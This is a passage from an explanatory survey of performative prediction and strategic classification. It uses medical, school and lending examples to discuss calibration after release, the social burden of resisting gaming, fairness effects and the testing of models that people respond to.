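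The model in the radiotherapy example would fail a check of *calibration*, which compares predicted risks with actual rates, because it predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 30% of those patients survived. Researchers check calibration much less often than AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after release, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model must therefore lose its calibration, so losing it is not by itself a reason to withdraw the model.

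These results use no patient data, and real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, but similar situations are easy to imagine. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, a treatment that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If ECMO improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records wouldn't show the improvement, because those patients would no longer receive the treatment.

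A self-fulfilling prediction doesn't always change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that do from those that change only how the outcome comes about, as when doctors withdraw care from a patient who would have died anyway. The records look the same in both cases, so doctors can't use them to tell which predictions did harm.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* partially addresses such worries by proposing to give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced and to learn from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. This could stop a model from learning from its own mistakes. But doctors may have treated those patients because the patients seemed stronger than predicted, in which case their survival would make treatment look more effective than it is for others with poor predictions.

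### Calibrated forecasts that achieve little

An institution could aim only for forecasts that are calibrated after release, meaning that they match the outcomes they cause. Perdomo's 2025 method finds such forecasts by making them for one person at a time.

For each new person, the method adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast) at every possible forecast p from 0 to 1, giving more weight to errors on similar people with forecasts close to p. If the total is positive even at p = 1, past forecasts were too low and the method forecasts 1. If the total is negative even at p = 0, it forecasts 0. Otherwise it chooses a p at which the total is zero. After n people, the institution keeps all n versions of the forecasting rule and uses one at random for each new person. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

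Perdomo also proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes, forecasts that pass a suitable set of calibration tests are performatively stable, so they can be as bad as any other stable model. Suppose the true chance of success is 1 percentage point above any forecast of up to 50%, and 1 point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecast of 100% has an error of only 0.01 and leads to success 99% of the time. A forecast of 0% has the same error but leads to success only 1% of the time.

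### Predicting the outcome under a fixed decision

Another approach is to predict something that the institution's decision can't change. The school could predict each pupil's chance of graduating *without help*. If a warning led to help and the pupil graduated, the prediction wouldn't count as wrong, because it was about what would happen without help. Researchers call a target *counterfactual* when it describes what would happen under conditions that may not occur.

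But the school sees this outcome only for pupils it didn't help, who may differ from those it did help. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that these methods need either large randomised trials or records of everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

Repeated predictions can also count a treatment's benefit twice. Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk with and without a blood-pressure drug, and the patient starts taking it. At the next visit, the patient's lower blood pressure already reflects the drug, so a model that also subtracts the drug's benefit counts it again. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) avoids this by keeping such measurements at the level they would have had without treatment. On the records of 4 million people in Britain, a simpler model gave inconsistent risks over time, while the new model gave consistent ones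 and still ranked patients well.

Risk without treatment may still be the wrong basis for deciding whom to treat. In the radiotherapy example, treatment saves 20 of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and none with slow-growing ones. To find this out, the hospital has to compare predicted survival with and without treatment.

Diagnosis is easier in one respect, because a model's suggestion may affect whether a patient survives but not whether the patient has pneumonia. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use this to estimate a range for how patients would fare with an updated model, based on a randomised trial of earlier ones. Their main assumption is that a correct suggestion never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. Trial data can disprove this assumption but can't prove it. They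 have tested the method only in a partly simulated study. It wouldn't suit dropout warnings, because a warning can change whether the student drops out.

### One model for several goals

An institution that can predict the outcome of every available decision can choose its goal later. Suppose a school can either label a pupil low-risk and do nothing, or label the pupil high-risk and provide help. The pupil has a 70% chance of graduating with the first label and an 80% chance with the second.

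- To maximise graduations, the school should choose "high risk".
- To make its labels come true as often as possible, it should choose "low risk", which is right 70% of the time. "High risk" would be right only 20% of the time.
- If a graduation is worth $15,000 to the school and help costs $2,000, it should choose "low risk", because a 10-point increase is worth only $1,500.

We can answer all three questions with the same two probabilities. Kim and Perdomo call a model a *performative omnipredictor* if it can be used this way for a whole set of goals. For each goal, the decisions the model recommends must cause outcomes nearly as good as those caused by the best rule in some chosen class. Ordinary methods for finding a performatively optimal model must be rerun from scratch whenever the goal changes.

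The omnipredictor's probabilities only have to be good enough that the recommended decisions can't be much improved. They don't have to be right for every person, which might be impossible. Kim and Perdomo prove that such a model always exists, and that its size depends on how complicated the goals and rules are, not on how complicated the real causes of graduation are. They can also make it work when the mix of people changes for other reasons, within limits set in advance. The theory covers yes-or-no outcomes and a fixed list of decisions, but not people who change their features to get a better decision.

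The training method assumes data in which the institution assigned decisions at random, regardless of people's features. To collect such data, a school would have to withhold help from some pupils it believed to be at high risk. Wisconsin's records can't replace such an experiment, because the labels were determined by the scores. Labels were nearly random only for pupils close to a cut-off, and 1,888 pupils were close to the high-risk one.

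## Who pays for a robust classifier

Methods for resisting gaming mostly measure a classifier by the institution's mistakes and leave out the effort applicants make to get accepted. In the example with scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, people above 5 are qualified, each extra point takes 1 unit of effort, and acceptance is worth 2 units. Raising the published cut-off from 5 to 7 removes all the institution's mistakes. But qualified people with scores between 5 and 7, who used to get in without any effort, now need 1 unit each on average to reach 7. They make up 40% of qualified people, so the average over all qualified people is 0.4 units.

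Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this average the *social burden* of a classifier f:

B(f) = E[min over x′ with f(x′) = 1 of c(x, x′) | Y = 1].

For each qualified person, this measure takes the lowest cost of reaching any accepted profile x′, which is zero for people who already have one. It counts that cost even for people who decide that acceptance isn't worth it, so it doesn't depend on how people respond.

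| Cut-off | Error | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0% | 0.4 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.9 |

Going from 5 to 6 removes as many mistakes as going from 6 to 7, but adds only a third as much burden.

### The trade-off with accuracy

Milli and colleagues prove that an institution can't avoid this trade-off under certain conditions. The main condition is that the costs of changing a profile are *outcome-monotonic*. A change is free if it doesn't raise a person's predicted chance of being qualified, and otherwise it costs more the higher the new chance is. People then aim for the accepted profile with the lowest predicted chance, so any fixed rule works like a cut-off on that chance. An institution that starts with the cut-off that would be best if nobody gamed can make fewer mistakes only by raising the cut-off, which makes it harder for qualified people to reach.

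The proof also assumes that gaming never changes the true outcome. Like the separable costs described earlier, outcome-monotonic costs let people trade one feature for another. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan object in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) that a student can't raise a test score at no cost by accepting a worse record of other activities.

Randomised rules can offer a better trade-off than fixed ones. Under the earlier rule, where the chance of acceptance rises from 0 at a score of 4 to 1 at a score of 6, nobody games, but qualified people scoring between 5 and 6 may be rejected. The average burden on qualified people is 0.1, in lost acceptances. A fixed cut-off of 6 places the same average burden on them, but has an error rate of 10%, compared with 5% for the randomised rule.

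An institution that retrains instead of planning ahead can also end up imposing a lower burden. In the example, if everyone best responds, any cut-off from 6 to 7 is stable, because at least half of the people who move up to it are qualified and the institution has no reason to refuse them. Milli and colleagues prove that such equilibria generally form a range, and that the strictest is the rule a planning institution would choose. However, a real institution may not find a stable cut-off, given Jagadeesan and colleagues' result on people who never respond.

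### Groups with lower scores or higher costs

The burden can fall more heavily on one group if its qualified members have lower scores or find it harder to raise them.

Milli and colleagues give an example of how lower scores can arise, in which an employer counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do careful applicants writing in a second language, who therefore look less qualified than they are. Suppose the scores of qualified people are spread evenly from 5 to 10 in group A and from 5 to 8 in group B. With a cut-off of 6, the burden is 0.10 for A and 0.17 for B. Raising the cut-off to 7 increases the burdens to 0.40 and 0.67, which quadruples the gap between the groups. Milli and colleagues prove that the gap always grows with the cut-off for a broad class of costs, including linear ones.

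If the groups have the same scores but B's costs are κ times A's, the gap is (κ − 1) times A's burden, so it also grows with the cut-off. Costs here include time and opportunity as well as money. Milli and colleagues cite a study of universities that gave both men and women an extra year to qualify for tenure after the birth of a child. The policy widened the gap between men's and women's tenure rates, possibly because men had more time for research during that year.

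To see how this might work in lending, Milli and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. A score of 58 typically qualified someone for a prime-rate loan. People counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. Among people who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than White borrowers. Assuming that each extra point costs a fixed amount, Milli and colleagues calculated the burden on each group at every cut-off. The gap between the groups grew as the cut-off rose, and grew faster when they also assumed that each point cost Black borrowers more.

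The score distributions in this experiment are real, but the costs are invented and nobody changed their score. Under a linear cost, doubling the cost per point doubles the gap. The experiment therefore supports the claim about which group would bear the higher cost, but it can't show how large either group's cost is.

### Mistakes that favour one group

Unequal costs also affect who is accepted. Hu and colleagues study an institution that must use the same rule for everyone, as the law often requires. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and start with the same scores, and acceptance is worth 2 to everyone. If each extra point costs 1 for members of A and 2 for members of B, members of A will raise their scores by up to 2 points to be accepted, and members of B by up to 1.

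| Cut-off | Unqualified members of A who get in | Qualified members of B who miss out | Overall error | Burden on A | Burden on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% of group A | None | 5% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 6.5 | 5% of group A | 5% of group B | 5% | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 7 | None | 10% of group B | 5% | 0.40 | 0.80 |

An institution that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one of these cut-offs over another, but both groups are better off with 6. Every mistake favours A or harms B. Hu and colleagues prove that any sensible rule makes only these kinds of mistakes when one group's costs are higher, including rules that use several features if costs are linear. Their result holds even when the institution knows both groups' costs exactly. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm can achieve near-perfect accuracy when everyone has the same costs, but this generally can't be achieved when one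 group's costs are higher.

### Fair lending that lowers credit scores

An institution might respond by requiring its classifier to treat groups equally. Two common requirements are *demographic parity*, accepting the same share of each group, and *equal opportunity*, accepting the same share of each group's qualified members. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) ask whether such rules leave the disadvantaged group better off later when nobody games the classifier.

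In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. Suppose a bank earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. Repaying adds 50 points and defaulting removes 100, so a loan raises the borrower's score on average if the chance of repayment is above 67%. Of 100 people in the disadvantaged group, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 40% chance.

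| Loans to the group | Average change in score | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (most profitable) | +7.0 | 10 |
| 50 | +10.8 | 2.5 |
| 80 | −1.3 | −57.5 |

The group gains if demographic parity leads the bank to make 50 loans, but if it leads to 80, defaults lower the group's average score. This drop is more likely when the group is small and the bank lends to most of the larger group, because the bank then loses less by raising the smaller group's lending rate than by cutting the larger group's. Equal opportunity can also lead to too many loans, or to fewer than the bank would make without a fairness rule.

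Liu and colleagues prove that maximising profit never lowers a group's average score if every profitable loan also helps the borrower on average. That condition is plausible because a default costs a bank most of the loan, while repayment earns it only interest. But if the bank underestimates the group's chances of repaying, it lends too little, and a fairness rule is more likely to help.

They suggest choosing the policy that raises the group's scores most, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would make 50 loans and give up 7.5 in profit. It would need to know how loans affect people's scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a method that needs data on how people fared after earlier decisions, but no formula for this effect.

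A fairer policy can also benefit the bank later. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares policies that weight fairness differently, after each has changed the population. For example, the bank expects no profit today from lending to a person with an 80% chance of repaying, but the loan would raise their score by 20 points on average and make them a better customer next time. If fairness means helping the worst-off group, and such loans leave disadvantaged borrowers less costly to the bank than refusals would, a bank that gives fairness little or no weight could have chosen a fairer policy that was at least as good for both sides. If fairness means equal treatment, the bank may refuse more of the advantaged group, so its gain from the disadvantaged group must also outweigh its loss from the advantaged group.

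These results depend on what the bank counts as a loss. Valdrighi and colleagues show that if the bank counts prediction errors, its loss may fall because people become *less* qualified, which can make them easier to classify. A bank that reports higher accuracy after adopting a fairer policy may therefore have harmed its borrowers.

### Fairness measures that change after release

A classifier can also stop meeting a fairness requirement because decisions change the outcomes used to check it. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) gives an example in which a model predicts whether loan applicants will become homeowners. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants become homeowners. A loan multiplies their odds by ten, which raises the share to 81%. The model uses only income, and at first its predictions are equally reliable for men and women.

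Suppose loan officers used to approve 30% of low-income applicants and now approve 90% of those in one of the two groups, to help people the model predicts won't buy a home. Under the example's settings, the share of these predictions that come true falls from 55% to 24% in that group and stays at 55% in the other. The model now fails a test of equal reliability, although the only change was that one group got more help.

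Mishler and Dalmasso recommend checking fairness against what would have happened without the loan, which is as hard to measure as other counterfactual targets. Demographic parity ignores outcomes, so it avoids this problem, but it holds after release only if people's features stay the same.

### Gaming a fair classifier

When people change their features, a classifier trained to be fair can become less fair than an ordinary one. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) calls this a *fairness reversal*. In an invented example, an ordinary classifier has a cut-off of 6. Many members of group A score just above 6, so raising the cut-off to 7 brings the groups' acceptance rates closer together. Then everyone learns how to raise their score by up to 2 points.

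| | Ordinary cut-off of 6 | Fair cut-off of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody games | A 45%, B 20% (gap 25 points) | A 20%, B 10% (gap 10 points) |
| Everyone can add 2 points | A 80%, B 60% (gap 20 points) | A 70%, B 40% (gap 30 points) |

The members of A whom the fair rule excluded were close to the new cut-off, so they could easily get back in. This happens even though both groups find gaming equally easy.

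For a single feature, Estornell and colleagues prove that a reversal occurs for some range of gaming ability if and only if the fair classifier has the higher cut-off. The proof assumes that the gap between the groups rises and then falls as the cut-off increases, as it did for most features in their data. The stricter classifier can also become the more accurate one, because a higher cut-off is harder to game.

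In simulations of gaming against classifiers with several features, reversals were common in data on law students and on crime in different communities. They were infrequent in data on reoffending, where the most predictive features had a weaker link to race.

An institution could try to prevent reversals by hiding its fairness rule, but it may then admit fewer qualified people. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv and colleagues prove that publishing only a list of possible rules produces a smaller gap than publishing the true rule and admits more qualified people than hiding it. But the gap grew as simulated applicants learned. At the slowest learning rate in one test, it rose from 0.170 after 5 attempts to 0.188 after 40, while the measure of how many qualified people got in rose from 0.545 to 0.573. Since applicants eventually work out the true rule, the protection may be temporary.

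### Treating similar people alike

Equal averages between groups can still hide unequal treatment of similar people. With a cut-off of 7 in the original example, someone who starts at 5.01 spends 1.99 and gets in, while someone who starts at 4.99 spends nothing and gets refused. *Individual fairness* rules out such jumps by requiring that

|P(x₁) − P(x₂)| ≤ M‖x₁ − x₂‖,

where P(x) is the chance of acceptance for someone who starts with features x, and M is a limit that the institution chooses. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that, under mild conditions, no fixed cut-off can meet this requirement, or a similar one for what people spend.

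They propose drawing a cut-off at random for each applicant, who then responds to it. If the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 8, the two people have a 50.5% and a 49.5% chance of being accepted, but the institution's error rate rises from 0% to 5%. Their method finds the most accurate distribution of cut-offs that isn't too concentrated at any point.

| | Largest difference in treatment per unit of distance | F1 score |
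|---|---|---|
| Credit scores, fixed cut-off | 4.42 | 0.986 |
| Credit scores, random cut-off | 0.10 | 0.975 |
| Law students, fixed cut-off | 3.16 | 0.680 |
| Law students, random cut-off | 0.18 | 0.545 |

On the credit data, enforcing individual fairness barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, but on the law school data it lowered the score substantially. It also didn't reliably reduce the gap in acceptance rates between groups. On the law school data, a mild version of the method increased the gap from 44 to 48 percentage points, although the strictest version reduced it to 35.

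The method also equalises only people's chances. Two identical applicants can draw different cut-offs, and the fairness of the draw may not console the applicant who gets the higher one.

### Reducing the burden

The simplest way to reduce the burden is to accept some gaming. Milli and colleagues argue that the right cut-off will usually lie between the one chosen without regard to gaming and the one that minimises mistakes. For example, after a disaster, people in need may find it very hard to prove their need, but an aid organisation can't afford to help everyone who games the rule. If people gradually learn to game, the organisation can also start with a low cut-off and raise it over time. In the running example, a cut-off of 6 lowers the burden from 0.4 to 0.1 but admits the 10% of applicants who score between 4 and 5. If those people default on loans, accepting them may harm them as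 well as the lender.

An institution can make this choice explicit by adding the burden to its training objective:

minimise error + λB.

In the example, the best cut-off is 5 + 1/(2λ), up to a maximum of 7. With λ = 0.5, the institution is willing to accept 5 percentage points more error to reduce the average burden by 0.1, so it chooses a cut-off of 6. With λ below 0.25, the penalty has no effect and the cut-off stays at 7. Besides giving up accuracy, the institution must know how burdensome gaming is for qualified people. If it measures this mostly among people who find gaming easy, it will underestimate the burden on everyone else. An average can also hide a heavy burden on a small group, so the institution may need a separate penalty for the gap in burden between groups.

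Separate cut-offs for each group can do better still. In the example where points cost B twice as much, a cut-off of 7 for A and 6 for B would remove every mistake and keep B's burden at 0.2. But Liu and colleagues warn that such rules may face legal challenges.

Alternatively, the institution can help the disadvantaged group pay. Suppose it uses a cut-off of 6 for both groups and then offers to cover half of B's costs. Both groups can now raise their scores by 2 points, so the institution can remove all its mistakes by raising the cut-off to 7. A member of B who starts at 5.5 used to spend 1 to reach 6, and now spends 1.5 to reach 7, even with the subsidy. The institution is better off, but no member of either group gains, and many members of B lose. Members of A also have to reach the higher cut-off without any help.

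Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the institution chooses the best subsidy for its own goals. In one example, scores run from 0 to 1 and the institution pays 44% of group B's costs. It raises the cut-off from 0.398 to 0.546, and its error rate falls from 6.4% to 2.4%. About 5% of group B, all of them qualified, lose their places. A member of B who starts at 0.35 now spends 99% of what acceptance is worth to them, up from 47%.

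Subsidies don't always do this. If the cut-off had been 7 from the start, the subsidy would have let in qualified members of B who previously couldn't reach it. Hu and colleagues say that an institution can avoid the harm by keeping its rule unchanged when it introduces a subsidy. With the cut-off kept at 6, B's burden would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, but unqualified members of B could also get in, and the overall error rate would double to 10%. The institution would be paying for a subsidy that increased its errors, so it may break a promise to keep the cut-off at 6 unless someone enforces it.

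Rewarding real improvement avoids much of the conflict. If the extra points are real, a cut-off of 5 makes no mistakes and puts no burden on people who are already qualified. But improvement is hard to reward because doing so requires causal knowledge, and rewarding it doesn't give everyone the same opportunity. The 20% of group A who score between 3 and 5 would improve enough to get in, but only the 10% of group B who score between 4 and 5 would. Hu and colleagues warn that this may be more troubling than gaming, because the resulting inequality would appear justified. The members of A who got in really would be better qualified, and the records wouldn't show that members of B had to pay twice as much for the same improvement.

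## Testing a model before and after release

The usual test of a classifier measures its error on a *held-out set* of old records that the developer didn't use for fitting. Those records come from people who were responding to the previous policy. Take the example in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, people above 5 are qualified, each extra point costs 1 and acceptance is worth 2. On held-out records from before anyone responded, a cut-off of 5 has an error rate of zero and a cut-off of 7 has an error rate of 20%. After release, the two error rates swap, so the test favours the worse cut-off.

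A better procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the error on held-out records. This catches ordinary mistakes and shows how the model would do if nobody responded.
2. Simulate people's responses at several plausible costs, and write down what the lender should see after release in each case.
3. Release the model to a small, randomly chosen group, and keep everyone else under the old policy.
4. Compare the results with the forecasts.

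### From simulation to a limited release

These are the error rates that the first two steps would give in the example:

| Cut-off | Nobody responds | A point costs 2 | A point costs 1 | A point costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 6 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 7 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 8 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Each column has a different best cut-off, so the lender needs to know which column describes its applicants. Suppose it tries a cut-off of 7 on 1,000 of them. It will accept about 30% if nobody responds, and 40%, 50% or 70% if a point costs 2, 1 or 0.5. The standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, so the lender can tell these cases apart before anyone has repaid a loan. It can check whether scores were changing anyway by looking at the applicants who stay under the old policy.

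A forecast can match the trial and still be wrong about other models. The lender would also accept 40% if a point costs 1 but only half of applicants know the rule. Both explanations give an error rate of 10% at a cut-off of 7. But at a cut-off of 6, the error rate would be 0% if a point costs 2, and 10% if only half of applicants know the rule. The lender could tell which is right by trying a second cut-off. A trial will also understate the response if the people in it don't learn the new rule.

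Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, use small variations like these to measure the response. One group gets the main model and, for each parameter, another group gets a version with that parameter raised slightly. The difference between the two groups, divided by the size of the change, estimates the effect of that parameter. If each group has 2,000 people, about half of whom are accepted, and the two cut-offs differ by 0.5, the estimated effect per point has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the cut-offs differ by 0.1, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. A bigger change gives a more precise estimate but can hide variation in the response between the two cut-offs. A model with 50 parameters also needs 50 extra groups.

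### How research papers test their methods

Most papers test their classifiers only in simulation. Researchers typically take real data on people and their outcomes, then write a rule for how each person would respond to the classifier. The Kenyan smartphone experiment is a rare live test.

Researchers often use the same few datasets. In their work on prospect theory, Lv and colleagues used census records for predicting adults' incomes (48,842 people), credit-card defaults (30,000), German credit applications (1,000), spam emails (4,601), a health survey on diabetes (253,680) and simulated mobile payments. Another common choice is Give Me Some Credit, from a 2011 Kaggle competition.

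The response rules vary more. In many papers, people choose the change that benefits them most after subtracting a penalty that grows with the size of the change. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulator, everyone shifts their features in proportion to the model's weights. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets each applicant lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if this gets them approved.

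The records in such a *semi-synthetic* test are real, but the response is the researchers' own choice. If they also train their method to expect that response, the test mostly shows that the method solves the problem they set it. Lv and colleagues' results show how much this matters. These are the accuracies of their two classifiers, one trained for rational applicants and the other for biased ones, on four of the six datasets:

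| Dataset | Rational applicants: rational classifier | Rational applicants: bias-aware classifier | Biased applicants: rational classifier | Biased applicants: bias-aware classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult incomes | 78.5% | 75.3% | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Spam | 83.9% | 82.9% | 78.4% | 89.3% |
| Mobile payments | 81.6% | 80.4% | 73.2% | 85.2% |
| German credit | 74.3% | 75.2% | 68.2% | 79.4% |

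The ranking of the two classifiers on adult incomes depends on which type of applicant responds. It also reverses on spam and mobile payments, although the rational classifier's lead there is small enough to be noise. On the other three datasets, the bias-aware classifier came first for both types of applicant. On all six, each classifier was more accurate on the type of applicant it was trained for than on the other type.

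The biased applicants also very closely matched the behavior that the bias-aware classifier was trained for. Lv and colleagues trained it on the assumption that people weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. In one test run, the three groups of simulated applicants used weights of 1.8, 2 and 2.25. A harder test would include biases that neither classifier was designed for.

Lv and colleagues used better evidence than most, because their records from Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments show how real people responded. The bias-aware classifier was 79.8% accurate on a hiring task and 78.3% on a medical one, compared with 68.4% and 71.9% for the rational classifier. But Lv and colleagues also estimated the strength of the biases from these two datasets, which gave the bias-aware classifier an advantage that a lender with a new group of applicants wouldn't have.

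### Checking stability

After a full release, the lender can check whether its model is stable by refitting it on part of the data collected since the release and comparing the old and new models on the rest. The lender also needs outcomes for applicants the model would refuse, so it has to accept a few of them at random. If the new model's loss is lower by more than chance would explain, the old model isn't stable.

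Comparing losses is safer than comparing parameters. In the example, a cut-off of 7 leaves nobody with a score between 5 and 7, so every cut-off in that range fits the new data perfectly. The software might return 6, which looks like a change even though 7 is stable. If the lender then released the cut-off of 6, its error rate would rise from 0% to 10%.

A small change after refitting can also hide a long way still to go. Suppose average savings are 10 + 0.9θ when the lender forecasts θ, so the stable forecast is 100. A forecast of 99 produces an average of 99.1. Refitting moves the forecast by only 0.1, although it is 1 away from the stable value. In general, if each refit shrinks distances by at least a factor ρ below 1, then

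distance to the stable model ≤ (change after one refit) / (1 − ρ).

A model can pass the check and still not be the best, because the check uses data from only one release. In the example, every cut-off from 6 to 7 is stable, but the error rate is 5% at 6.5 and zero at 7. The best model may also fail the check, as it did for the lender that gained by exaggerating its predictions.

### Limiting the loss of a model before its release

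The bandit method described earlier uses data from one release to rule out other models. Li and colleagues use a similar bound to loosen a lending rule in safe steps. In their example, software approves applicants whose predicted risk is at most 1 − λ and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The loss is the share of all applicants who are approved by the software and then fall seriously behind on payments. The lender wants to keep this share below a limit α.

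It starts at λ = 1, which they treat as approving nobody automatically, so the loss is zero. Before lowering the threshold from λ to λ′, it calculates

(loss of λ′ on data from λ) + c + τ(λ − λ′).

Here c allows for sampling error, and the term with τ allows for people's response to the change. Suppose λ = 0.7, and λ′ = 0.6 would have had a loss of 0.12 on the current data. If c = 0.04 and τ = 1.4, the total is 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.14 = 0.30, so a lender with a limit of 0.3 can release λ′. At each step the lender releases the lowest threshold that passes, and it stops when the steps become very small.

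The guarantee requires τ to be at least the true sensitivity, which here means how far the distribution of losses moves per unit of change in the threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the true sensitivity is usually unknown and suggest using knowledge of the problem to choose a high enough τ. A higher τ is safer but leads to smaller steps and more releases.

"Robust Classification When People Adapt to the Classifier" tests its method on Give Me Some Credit, with 2,000 applicants per release. The goal was a final loss between 0.218 and 0.3 with 90% probability. The sensitivity was at most 1.38, and the method met the goal when τ was at least that high. Some lower values of τ, such as 0.5, also kept the final loss below 0.3. The researchers could measure the sensitivity only because they had written the response rule themselves.

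Limiting rare, severe losses requires a larger allowance. To limit the average of the worst 10% of losses, τ must be at least ten times the sensitivity. The researchers used 10,000 applicants per release.

### Prediction sets that contain the truth

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's forecasts into sets that contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose a lender forecasts how much each borrower will have repaid after a year. It tests the model on 99 borrowers whose data it didn't use to fit the model, and sorts the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is $400, the lender gives each new borrower a range from $400 below the forecast to $400 above it. The range will contain the true amount at least 90% of the time on average, provided that new borrowers come from the same distribution as the 99.

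Releasing a model can break this condition. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies which guarantees hold once retraining has reached a stable model. Its measure of sensitivity, L, is the most that the probability of any event can change per unit of distance between two models. If the lender calibrates its ranges on fresh data collected under a model at distance e from the stable one, the ranges will contain the truth under the stable model at least 90% − Le of the time. With L = 0.5 and e = 0.1, that minimum is 85%.

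A lender that keeps its current model doesn't need to know L, because fresh data from that model already give 90%. This assumes that people respond to the model and not to the published ranges.

If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the chosen rate for every possible response unless it sometimes gives sets that include every outcome, which are useless. For example, suppose the lender publishes a repayment probability. In one town the true probability is always slightly higher than the published one, and in another it is always slightly lower. Retraining leads to a probability near 100% in the first town and near 0% in the second, so a useful set must contain only repayment in the first and only default in the second. But if the published and true probabilities differ by only 0.05 percentage points, data from 1,000 borrowers can't reliably show which town the lender is in.

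When L is below 1, a lender needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data to get the same precision as it would if nobody responded. That is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9. The formula that Mahrous and Di Pietro fitted to simulations implies about 200 cases with no response and 1,300 at L = 0.7, or roughly six times as many. The theoretical figure, which ignores constants, is 11 times. On Give Me Some Credit, ranges calibrated on data from before the response fell well below the 90% target as simulated borrowers changed their features more. Retraining first and calibrating on fresh data kept the ranges close to 90% but made them wider.

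They advise estimating L from trial releases. If L is 1 or more, they recommend making decisions depend less strongly on the predictions instead of collecting more data. But L depends on the units. In their lending example, L equals the effect of a loan on the chance of repayment times the highest density of applicants at any score. If a loan changes the chance by 0.1 and the density is 3 on a scale from 0 to 1, L is 0.3. On a scale from 0 to 100, L is 0.003 for the same behaviour. Comparing L with 1 makes sense in the two towns because the model and the outcome are both probabilities. For ordinary parametric models, their sharper guarantee requires Lβ/γ below 1, which is similar to the condition for retraining to converge.

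### Confidence intervals for a retrained model

A lender may also want to know how precisely its data determine the model itself, for example a published cut-off. An ordinary confidence interval accounts for sampling error in the latest data. But errors in earlier releases changed how people behaved, and so affected the latest data too. For a model with one parameter, Gao and colleagues show that the variance V after each refit follows

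V_{t+1} = g²V_t + S,

where S is the ordinary sampling variance and g is how far the next refit moves when the current model moves by one unit. If g stays at 0.57, V settles at about 1.5 times S, so the interval should be about 22% wider than usual.

They tested this on a simulated lender whose higher interest rates drive away safer borrowers, and on data about a programme that encourages students to see ability as something they can develop. In the second test, students with worse predictions were more likely to get help, and a neural network simulated the results. The table shows how often intervals that should contain the stable model 95% of the time did so:

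| Setting | One fit, no retraining | Retraining, latest sampling error only | Retraining, errors from all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, weak response | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Lending, strong response | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Student support | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |

Most of the improvement came from retraining. The correction for earlier errors mattered only when people responded strongly.

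Intervals for the stable model require εβ/γ to be below 1, and the lender must know an upper limit for this ratio to allow for the remaining distance to the stable model. The theory also requires the data to change smoothly with the model and every type of applicant to remain possible. This rules out perfect best response, as does the condition for retraining neural networks.

*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) also covers several lenders whose applicants can move between them. Its condition for stable models is that the squares of the lenders' separate ratios add up to less than 1. One lender with a ratio of 0.6 meets this condition, but four such lenders do not, because 4 × 0.36 = 1.44. The paper also gives intervals for the optimal model, which require an assumed form for the response instead of a limit on its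 strength. If that form is wrong, the interval describes the model that would be best under the assumed response, so it can be narrow and still miss the true optimum.

Trial releases can show that sensitivity is high, but they can't prove that it is low everywhere. Gao and colleagues note that their estimates describe the response only near the models already released. In their simulation with a strong response, raising the weight on a borrower's risk score from 0 to 0.1 increases the share of applicants from the high-risk group from 1% to 79%. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 has almost no effect on who applies, so a lender that tried only those two values would wrongly conclude that nobody responds.
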